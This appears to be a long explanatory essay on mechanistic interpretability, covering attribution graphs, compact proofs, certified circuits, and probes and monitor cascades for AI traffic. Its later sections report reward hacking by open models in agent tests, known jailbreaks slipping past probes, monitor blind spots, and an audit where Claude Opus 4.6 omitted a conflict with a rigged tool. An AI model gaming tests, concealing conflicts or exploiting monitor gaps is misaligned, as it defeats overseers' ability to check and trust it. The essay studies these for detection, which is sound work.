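Tracing one prompt with the same transcoder and settings should give the same graph each time. Variation comes from combining graphs from many prompts, changing the pruning thresholds or retraining the transcoder. A task may also have no single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits for individual prompts in the name task fall into several families, so a claim about the whole task may have to list a few mechanisms and when each applies. Even less is known about whether circuits carry over between models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*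 (2026) notes that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it exists in a larger version or in the same model trained from another random seed.

Barez and colleagues recommend measuring how well explanations agree across random seeds, small changes in settings and paraphrases of the prompt. A team that traces a sample of prompts could do this with moderate extra effort by retracing part of the sample with a second transcoder and looser pruning, and reporting how often the explanation changes.

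### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

A team might test whether graphs can help predict wrong answers, without trying to explain them. The most direct test is *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, in which researchers from Meta and the University of Edinburgh studied the step-by-step reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained per-layer transcoders with 131,072 features each and traced a graph at the last token of every reasoning step. They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as the count of features left after pruning, their strength, their spread over the layers, and how densely they were connected. Finally, they trained a standard classifier to predict from this list whether the step was wrong.

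The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For the first two, the researchers kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was right. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They dropped everything after the first mistake in each answer, because a later step can be correct and still rest on a wrong number.

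The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Classifier trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic graphs | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic graphs | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K graphs | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
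| Best method without graphs | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

On its own task, the graph classifier beat every alternative, including simple probes of the model's activations and several measures of the model's confidence. The best alternatives used only the model's output scores. The probes performed close to chance, and on two of the three tasks the best probe used the token embeddings, which are the input to the first layer. This suggests the probes were weak, so the comparison doesn't show whether the graph classifier would beat a good probe.

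The researchers also removed one group of numbers at a time. On arithmetic, the score fell from 92.5% to 88.3% without the statistics on how strong and influential the features were, but only to 90.9% without the measures of how the graph was connected. The signal therefore seems to come mostly from how active the features are, and less from the structure that distinguishes a graph from a list of features. Graphs traced before the model wrote the step scored 86.0% on arithmetic, so part of the signal appears only once the model has written the mistake.

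Even on arithmetic, the classifier would be hard to use as an alarm, because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. With a threshold that catches 95% of the errors, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms, so only 3% of its warnings would be real. On GSM8K, about 8% would be real. A stricter threshold raises this share but misses more errors.

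The classifier also transfers badly between tasks. When trained on logic and tested on GSM8K, it did worse than guessing. The statistical claim stopped holding when the inputs changed, even though all three tasks are fairly similar reasoning tasks. Training on all three recovered most of the performance, but that helps only if a team knows in advance which tasks its users will bring.

In one case, Llama computed 7 × 14 when it should have added 7 and 14 first. The researchers traced the warning to a strongly active multiplication feature, and when they set that feature to zero, the model solved the problem correctly. In a second case, they fixed an error by strengthening a multiplication feature. These two chosen examples show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they work. The researchers describe the method as a scientific tool that takes too much computation to check a production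 system.

### Reading the weights instead of the traces

The direct link between two transcoder features at the same token position depends on a virtual weight, a number that is the same for every prompt. So in principle, someone could list every feature that directly switches on Haiku's "can't answer" features without tracing any prompts.

The number of weights is an obstacle, since 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs. A more basic problem is that many of the weights don't reflect anything useful the model does. Because of superposition, two unrelated features usually have a weight between them, called an interference weight. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found many weights between features that were never active together over millions of tokens. They therefore scaled each weight according to how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This gives more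 sensible lists of weights, but the result depends on the text used for the scaling, so it again describes a distribution of prompts.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic examined the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million virtual weights when written out as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They measured each weight's effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's predictions on average. For samples of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, or how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight.

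A large weight can be misleading. For example, the model can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has any influence, it makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other paths in the model reliably outweigh it. Sorting the connections by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place.

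The largest positive weights of a feature for line breaks in computer code were misleading in a different way. They came from token positions, which suggests that the feature fires at certain places in a text. But the position signal also reaches the feature through attention, with the opposite sign, and the two contributions roughly cancel. The useful weights were negative ones that stop the feature from firing on other whitespace.

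Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the model's loss by about 0.01. Removing the bottom 85% raised it by 0.07, which means that the model gave the actual next token about 7% less probability on a geometric average. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million of the 331 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, performance fell sharply. In a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average, so a better ranking is unlikely to give a much shorter list. But helpfulness is very uneven, and the researchers estimate that about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of it.

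Turner and colleagues think the main obstacle is the choice of units. Describing the same model with better units, such as groups of tokens that share a language or a part of speech, might take far fewer weights. Nobody has found such a description yet, and the team's two measures take too much compute to apply to all the weights of a frontier model.

In 2025, a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggested that understanding a whole model from its weights may depend on being able to ignore interference weights. The one-layer results suggest that most of them can be ignored on ordinary text. But an attacker could look for an unusual prompt on which nothing outweighs a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions". A rise of 0.07 in the average loss doesn't limit the combined effect the discarded weights could have on such a prompt.

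## Proving a bound on behaviour from a known mechanism

A proof could limit the damage from such a prompt, because it covers every input in its set, including the worst. Unlike a bound from a sample, it has no confidence level and covers inputs too rare to appear in any sample. It needs a precise definition of a correct output, an exact description of the set of inputs, and an argument that takes less work than running the model on all of them. A known mechanism can help provide that argument.

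### Counting the work in a small example

A simplified model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to return the largest. It gives each number t a fixed positive weight w(t), adds up the weights of equal numbers, and returns the number with the highest total. On the list 5, 9, 5, 2, the totals are 2w(5), w(9) and w(2), so the model is right if w(9) is the largest total.

There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. At about ten operations each, trying them all takes roughly 170 million operations.

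Someone who knows how the model works needs far fewer checks. For a largest number m, the hardest lists contain m once and some smaller number j three times. The model gets these right if w(m) > 3w(j). If w(m) > 3w(m − 1) for every m from 1 to 63, the weights rise at every step, so w(m) > 3w(j) also holds for every smaller j. Sixty-three multiplications and 63 comparisons therefore prove that the model is right on every list. With lists of 20 numbers, there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, but the proof still takes 63 checks, with a factor of 19 instead of 3.

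Short proofs can also understate the model's accuracy. Suppose one check fails because w(41) is only 2.9 times w(40). The model is then wrong on exactly four lists, those with one 41 and three 40s. But the short proof doesn't treat lists individually, so it covers none of the 285,935 lists whose largest number is 41. The proven accuracy drops to 98.3%, although the true accuracy is almost 100%. A longer proof could recover nearly all of the difference by treating lists with three 40s as a separate case.

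### Compact proofs for a real transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for trained models on the same task. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each with one layer, one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 parameters. Each model saw less than 2.5% of the possible lists in training, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of all lists.

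The mechanism resembles the simplified model. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copies what it attends to. The order of the list hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such numbers.

Their theorems have the form

average over inputs of f(correct answer, model's output) ≥ b

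where f scores one output and b is the proven bound. Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a lower bound on accuracy. Each proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain program never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever weights someone feeds into it. The other is a record of running that program on one particular model. The argument is short, so the number of operations in the run serves as the length of the proof.

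The program sets everything the explanation leaves out to the values that would make the model perform worst, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the bound but can't make it false. Attribution graphs lack this safeguard, since a wrong graph can look as convincing as a right one.

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies. The table shows some of them, with the bound averaged over the 151 models.

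| Proof | Estimated operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and assume the worst of each group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Approximate the attention scores cheaply as well | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

The second proof relies on a theorem about this kind of transformer. If the model is right on all the simpler lists built from a list's numbers, with the same largest and last number, it is right on the list itself. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million but lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof never considers three numbers at a time. It is about 16 times shorter than the second, but its proven accuracy is another 25 points lower.

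Much of that loss comes from taking worst cases separately. Suppose one part of the model adds k to a score and another subtracts it, where k lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0. A proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses k = 0 for the first part and k = 10 for the second. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the shared part from one term to the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the third proof's bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

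The same strategies worked on longer lists. For lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the second proof gave bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. Trying every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 10²¹ times the compute used to train GPT-3.

These proofs also divide the inputs into groups and bound each group separately, so someone can reweight the groups when the traffic changes. But an attacker could send only lists from groups the proof does not cover, where the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

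The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the theorem does not strictly cover the running program. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to handle the difference but left that for later work.

### Small errors that add up

The last proof in the table is weak because of how errors combine. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated out the largest components of each matrix, which they could account for, leaving remainders that looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, these remainders shift the score of one number relative to another by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise is almost harmless.

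However, computing the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the four remainders together, which takes too many steps for a short proof. A short proof has to bound the product using properties of the separate matrices.

| How to bound the effect of the remainders | Largest possible shift | Equivalent steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them out and use the most the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
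| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply together a cruder measure of each matrix's size | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 43, the proof can't rule out that the head prefers a number to one that is five higher. With a bound of 2,732, it can't rule out anything, because the numbers span only 63 steps. The separate bounds are so loose because they assume the errors line up in the most damaging way at every multiplication. In the trained model they mostly don't, but nobody has a short argument for why. A more careful inequality brought the bound down to 5.7. A version of that inequality that takes even less compute gave 97, with a proven accuracy of only 29%.

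This obstacle is probably much worse in a deep model. If worst-case reasoning overstated the error by a factor of four at each of 18 layers, and the factors multiplied, the final bound would be about 70 billion times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why noise doesn't build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case arguments with heuristic ones about typical behaviour, which might give useful numbers but would not prove a bound for every input.

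### What a proof reveals about an explanation

A compact proof also tests the explanation it uses. Gross and colleagues compared models whose attention scores varied in how closely they followed a simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention". With proofs of the same length, models that followed the pattern more closely tended to get tighter bounds. For one proof strategy, how closely models followed it accounted for 41% of the variation in their bounds.

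Across all the strategies the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds, because they use it to shorten the proof, which discards detail. A bound is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality unless the length of the proof is also known.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. A researcher writes a program that takes the model and the explanation and returns a guaranteed bound on the model's performance, then scores the explanation by how tight the bound is and how little computation the program needs. This would be a stricter test than the usual interventions, which check only a few of the explanation's predictions.

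These models have no MLP blocks, which is a serious limit because circuit tracing is mostly about MLP blocks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the MLP blocks in models that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division. Earlier studies had described the algorithm in these models, but they either left the MLP unexplained or described it by listing its output on every input, which is no shorter than brute force. The paper formally proves how the MLP computes the functions that those studies had described. The task is still a small piece of arithmetic with a known right answer.

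### Circuits that provably match their network

A proof can also show that a circuit behaves like the network it came from. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find circuits with this guarantee in image classifiers. A circuit here is a subset of the network's parts, with the rest replaced by fixed values (known as patching).

Their first guarantee covers a continuous region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ from a given image by at most a small amount:

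for every z in the region, ‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the allowed difference. No finite number of test images could establish this, because the region contains infinitely many.

To check the guarantee, the researchers combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input, which they call a siamese encoding. An existing verification program can then search for an input in the region that makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. The researchers use α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a region of inputs. If the limits on the difference stay within δ, the guarantee holds.

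The second guarantee concerns the values that replace the rest of the network. A circuit might match the network when those values are zero but fail when they are slightly different. Hadad and colleagues therefore require the match to hold for every set of values the missing parts could take on any input in a region. The circuit receives the original image, while a separate copy of the full network receives any image from the region and supplies the values for the missing parts.

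The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (images for guiding aircraft on the ground). The units were single neurons for MNIST. For the other datasets they were filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. The table compares circuits certified by the verifier with circuits found by the usual method, which tests sampled inputs. Each figure is an average over 100 batches of images.

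| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling: circuit size | 16.5 | 12.6 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Sampling: share that hold over the region | 46.5% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Sampling: seconds per circuit | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Certified: circuit size | 19.2 | 15.8 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Certified: share that hold over the region | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Certified: seconds per circuit | 2,971 | 612 | 991 | 180 |

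The certified circuits are only slightly larger, so the sampled ones apparently failed because they lacked a few components. The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or average values held over the full range of replacement values, compared with 100% of the certified ones. Certification took thousands of times as long, and on CIFAR-10 it took about an hour and a half to find a single circuit with the patching guarantee.

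The guarantee covers small regions around chosen images, and it shows only that the circuit and the network agree. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certified circuit makes the same mistake. Still, a proof about a replacement model would need this kind of agreement over a whole set of inputs before anyone could apply it to the original model.

### Four meanings of "smallest"

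Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that matches the network, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four versions of that goal. In their example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Of its six components, A equals x₂, B and C equal x₁, D and E are 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and F is always 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1 and 0 otherwise, so its output always equals x₂.

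| Kind of circuit | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component breaks it | A, B, C, D, E |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | A |

In the second example, removing B or C alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves A, which works on its own. The last two examples have no component in common, and each meets a strong definition of minimality. Proving that an explanation is minimal therefore doesn't prove that it is unique.

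Stronger forms of minimality generally take more checks, each of which may need the verifier. For n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log n checks, and finding a locally minimal one takes up to about n². If adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match, however, one pass through the components gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when both guarantees are required at once, the replacement values range over at least the same region as the inputs, and the values that different parts of the network take can be freely combined.

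The cardinally minimal circuit is the matching circuit with the fewest components. A lower limit on its size comes from finding small groups of components such that every matching circuit must include at least one member of each group. In some runs, the simple one-pass search had already found a circuit of that size.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, which is too many to try. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) found in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many versions of the problem in MLPs, there is almost certainly no method that avoids this search.

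One problem is to decide whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the network on a single input. This is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case fast would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and no one has found one in decades of trying. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers, and finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also hard.

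The difficulty is that an MLP can compute any logical formula, so hard questions about formulas become hard questions about networks. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) acts as AND, one that computes ReLU(1 − a) acts as NOT, and the two can be combined to build any formula. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) used a construction of this kind to show that some questions about which inputs explain an MLP's decision are hard.

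The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the model on every input. You can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs may require searching for a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look accurate on test data fail on other data.

Fast methods can find a quasi-minimal circuit on one input, or neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another. Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a small group is also practical, since ten neurons have only 1,024 combinations. This check could catch features that compensate for one another.

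Worst-case results show that, under standard complexity conjectures, no fast method can find circuits in every possible network. Trained networks, however, may have structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since current methods often find circuits that are inaccurate, larger than necessary or very sensitive to settings. They argue that popular methods, which delete one component at a time, do well mainly because they solve the easier problem of finding quasi-minimal circuits.

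The results also don't rule out attribution graphs or proofs. The backward passes that compute a graph take a predictable amount of computation because they don't search for the smallest explanation. A proof can use any mechanism that gives a good enough bound, and Gross and colleagues found their mechanism by studying the model's matrices by hand. For guarantees about large models, the growth of worst-case errors is probably the more immediate obstacle.

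### Why an attribution graph is not a proof

One way to turn the "DAG" trace into a theorem would be to consider every four-word name built from a list of 1,000 words, followed by an opening bracket and the first initial. The claim would be that the model's most likely next token is always the remaining three initials, whenever these form a single token. This would cover up to 10¹² prompts.

The graph covers one name in the set. For another name, the frozen attention patterns, normalisation factors and transcoder errors would all change, and different features would become active. A proof would need to bound how much each of these can change across the whole set.

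The error nodes are the hardest part. Away from the traced prompt, they could take any values that the original MLP blocks and the transcoder allow, and the proof has to assume the most harmful combination. A small average reconstruction error doesn't limit the error on any particular name. Any limits on the error nodes would then have to be carried through up to 18 layers, with the same build-up that ruined the shortest proofs for a one-layer model.

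In principle, a verifier could compare the original and replacement models side by side, as Hadad and colleagues do for circuits. But even the smallest transcoder Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model has 300,000 features, while the largest certified circuits had about 66 filters on average. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models, though it is improving quickly. Gross and colleagues left open whether their approach can scale. Neither their proofs nor the certified circuits cover a model trained on ordinary text.

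### Writing down what the model should do

Even a verifier with unlimited compute would need a formal statement of the correct behaviour. A one-line formula can define the largest number in a list. But for most of what people want from a language model, such as honest answers or refusals to help with a crime, nobody has a formula that a program could check on every output.

The set of inputs is also hard to define. Changing each pixel of an image slightly leaves the picture much the same, but replacing one word of a request with "not" can reverse its meaning, so text has no natural neighbourhood of similar inputs. A human reader understands "every way of asking for a password-stealing program", but the phrase doesn't define a set precisely enough for a proof. The disguised request that Haiku refused shows how much such wordings can differ from ordinary language.

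Some narrower properties have exact definitions that a program can check, such as whether an agent's tool call is well formed, whether an output contains a particular secret string, or whether two versions of a model choose the same token. Theorems about these properties would be useful, but each would leave out most of what could go wrong. For example, a well-formed command can still delete the wrong file, and a model can reveal a secret by spelling it backwards.

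Another option is to have a second model judge the outputs and use its verdict as f in the theorem. The theorem is then precise, but it is about the judge's verdicts, so a harmful answer that the judge accepts counts as acceptable. The proof would also be longer because it would have to cover both models, and an attacker would only need an input that makes the judge err.

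## Using interpretability on live traffic and in release decisions

Nobody can yet prove a bound for a model that the public uses, so developers rely on samples, monitors and audits. Circuit tracing alone would cover only a tiny share of traffic. Suppose a hypothetical service receives a billion prompts of 100 tokens a day, and its operator spends 1% extra compute on explaining them. That is enough for ten million prompt passes (runs of a prompt through the model). A complete trace of one output token on Claude 3.5 Haiku takes about 23,500 prompt passes, so the operator can trace one output token in each of about 425 prompts a day. If all 425 traces are clean, the 3/n rule puts the day's failure rate below about 0.7%, which could still mean about seven million failures.

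The real number of traces could be about twice as high, because the average backward pass covers only half the model. Prompt length matters much more. With 10,000-token prompts, the operator could run only four traces a day, and four clean traces show only that the failure rate is below 53%. The operator could pool a month of short traces to bound the failure rate at about 0.02%, provided that neither the traffic nor the model changed in that time.

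Someone also has to read the graphs. At one to two hours each, 425 graphs would keep 50 to 100 people busy full time.

Tracing is a poor use of money if the aim is only to count bad answers. A second model of the same size could read a short exchange using about as much compute as one prompt pass, so the same budget would cover ten million exchanges. If it found no bad answers and missed none, the upper bound on the rate of bad answers would be three in ten million. Tracing is worth its cost only when the operator needs to know how the model reached an answer.

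### What each method costs

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score for one property. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a beginner's guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea with a model of three neurons. A researcher averages the neurons' activity over many texts about cats and gets, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These three numbers define a direction, and activity that points the same way suggests that the current text is about cats. In general the score is

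score = w · x + b

where x is the residual stream at one token, w is the direction and b is a constant. For a model with the width of Gemma 2 9B, this takes about 7,200 operations per token. The model itself uses about 18 billion.

A transcoder pass computes the activity of every feature. For the 5-million-feature transcoder described earlier, this takes about 36 billion operations per token, twice as many as the model itself uses. A generated explanation is a short text in which a second model of the same size describes the activity at one token. The text can be almost 500 tokens long.

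| Method | Compute for a 100-token prompt, in prompt passes | Prompts covered per day for 1% extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| One probe at one layer, every token | 0.0000004 | All of them, for 0.004% of the budget |
| Transcoder pass, every token | 1.9 | 5 million |
| Generated explanation of one token | up to 5 | 2 million |
| Generated explanation of every token | up to 500 | 20,000 |
| Trace limited to 7,500 features | 7,500 | 1,300 |
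| Complete trace of one output token | 23,500 | 425 |

The probe and transcoder rows use the dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, and the last row uses Haiku's 235 active features per token, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. The figures in the explanation rows are probably too low, because writing a token takes more GPU time than reading one. Still, a complete trace takes about 60 billion times as much compute as a probe, and no plausible correction would eliminate that difference.

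A probe needs so little extra compute because the model has already computed x to answer. Probing stored transcripts requires running the model again. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents, which covered 481 million transcripts. At 425 traces a day, tracing one output token from each would take about 3,100 years. If the transcripts averaged 2,000 tokens, rerunning a model the size of Gemma 2 9B over all of them would take roughly 10,000 H100 hours and cost about $30,000. The probes would add almost nothing to that.

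A developer who finds an important feature in a trace can also monitor it on all traffic with the same compute as a probe, because computing one transcoder feature takes a single row of the encoder matrix. But the trace shows only that the feature mattered on one prompt, so the developer would still have to measure how often it fires on harmless text and how often it fails to fire when the unwanted behaviour occurs.

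### Probes in production

Large developers already use probes as the first stage of a cascade. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers that monitors the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds, with the aim of stepping in before an incident escalates.

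According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest on the LessWrong forum, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both monitor for misuse by running probes first and passing suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic reads all layers of the model and classifies the whole exchange, both the user's input and the model's output, while DeepMind reads a single middle layer and checks only the input. Reading every layer still takes little compute, since 42 probes on Gemma 2 9B would add about one part in 60,000. Whether the monitor covers the input or the whole exchange has a larger effect on what it can catch than the number of layers it reads, because an input-only monitor can act before the model writes anything but cannot check the output.

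A hypothetical example shows why developers put the stages in this order. Suppose 10,000 of a billion daily exchanges are harmful. The probe catches 90% of them and also flags 1% of the harmless ones. A reviewing model then reads every flagged exchange, catches 95% of the harmful ones, and wrongly passes on 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Extra compute |
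|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9,000 | 10 million | almost none |
| Reviewer on all traffic | 9,500 | 1 million | 100% |
| Probe, then reviewer | 8,550 | 10,000 | 1% |

Only one flag in about 1,100 is real with the probe alone, compared with nearly half when both stages are used, which leaves investigators about 18,550 cases to handle. The two stages together miss 1,450 exchanges, and a better reviewer cannot recover the 1,000 of these that the probe never flagged.

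The operator would also find it hard to learn that those 1,000 exist. They are among 990 million unflagged exchanges, so a random audit of 10,000 unflagged exchanges has about a 1% chance of including even one. Operators can therefore use live traffic to estimate a monitor's false alarms well, but not its misses. OpenAI acknowledges in a post on measuring alignment that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that findings from its researchers' internal use may not carry over to other settings. The company also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where it knows the right answer. The miss rate from these tests applies to attacks like the ones tested.

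Attacks that differ from the training data are the main threat to a probe's error rates. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports strong results for Anthropic's probes when testers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind studied offensive hacking, which the digest describes as harder, and found that known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method it tried. Although low for a filter, that rate is high for a reliability guarantee, and it doesn't cover new attacks. Neither study covers misalignment, where the harmful intent comes from the model rather than the user.

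### Detecting reward hacking

Goodfire tested probes on reward hacking, a kind of misalignment in which a model satisfies the measure of success in a task without doing the task, for example by copying a known answer. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three strong open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests of AI agents. Its definition is broad and includes runs in which the model recognises that it is in a test and reasons about hidden checks, as well as runs in which it reproduces a memorised solution.

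The researchers looked for an internal signal with a simple method called difference in means. They took short synthetic code examples and calculated

v = average of x over examples with cheating − average of x over examples without

If an example contains cheating, x should point further in the direction v. To check what v represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activate it most. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in use. Another described a program that hid information in an image so that it could reconstruct the original later. Both passages are about gaming a measure and neither resembles the code examples, which is good evidence that v represents more than a quirk of the training set. However, the strongest examples are usually the easiest to interpret, and weaker activations could be much more mixed.

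Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning. The company sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be valuable. The share of a probe's warnings that are correct also depends on how common reward hacking is. If a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, 95% of its warnings are correct when half of all runs contain a hack, but only 15% are correct when one run in a hundred does. A team that tunes a probe on tests full of cheating should therefore expect many more false alarms per real case on ordinary work.

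The probes could still be useful at that error rate because Goodfire proposes mild responses, such as pausing a training run or finding and repairing a broken task that rewards cheating. Wrongly blocking a customer does more damage than wrongly pausing a run, which wastes some compute, so the same probe may be good enough for training but not for deployment.

### Explanations in plain language

A probe detects only what someone thought to look for. In an audit before release, the more common problem is that a model has done something odd and nobody has a hypothesis about why. Attribution graphs can help, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), people still have to interpret the output of such tools. Anthropic's newer method turns an activation into text.

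Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h (the residual stream at one token and one layer) and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt vector ĥ is close to the original:

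loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A description that misses something important should lead to a poor reconstruction, so the verbaliser has a reason to include it.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This raised the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

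The descriptions still miss at least a fifth of the variance and contain errors. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. False claims were about as common late in training as early on. Claims about the model's internal state, unlike claims about the prompt, cannot be checked against the prompt.

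### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript the model replied in Russian, and descriptions of its activity mentioned Russian long before the reply began. These mentions started before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and the descriptions almost never mentioned unrelated languages.

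The descriptions suggested that the model was treating small cues as evidence of the user's native language. The team suspected faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language, and found such examples when it searched the training data. This is probably the method's most useful result in the audit, because it gave the developer a specific fault to fix and was confirmed by the data rather than by another reading of the model.

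Attribution graphs were among the methods used in a second case. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to mislead.

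An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. These features and a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's output, all influenced the answer, but the features for 91 had the stronger effect. The graph helped to rule out that the model had ignored the tool's output. It did not settle whether the omission was deceptive, which matters most for a release decision. The interpretation that it was deceptive rests on where the descriptions mentioned deception, and one transcript cannot show how often the behaviour occurs.

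It was sensible in this case to form a hypothesis with a method that produces readable text and then test it with a slower one. Compute is hardly an obstacle at this stage, since an auditor may want only a few dozen traces rather than millions.

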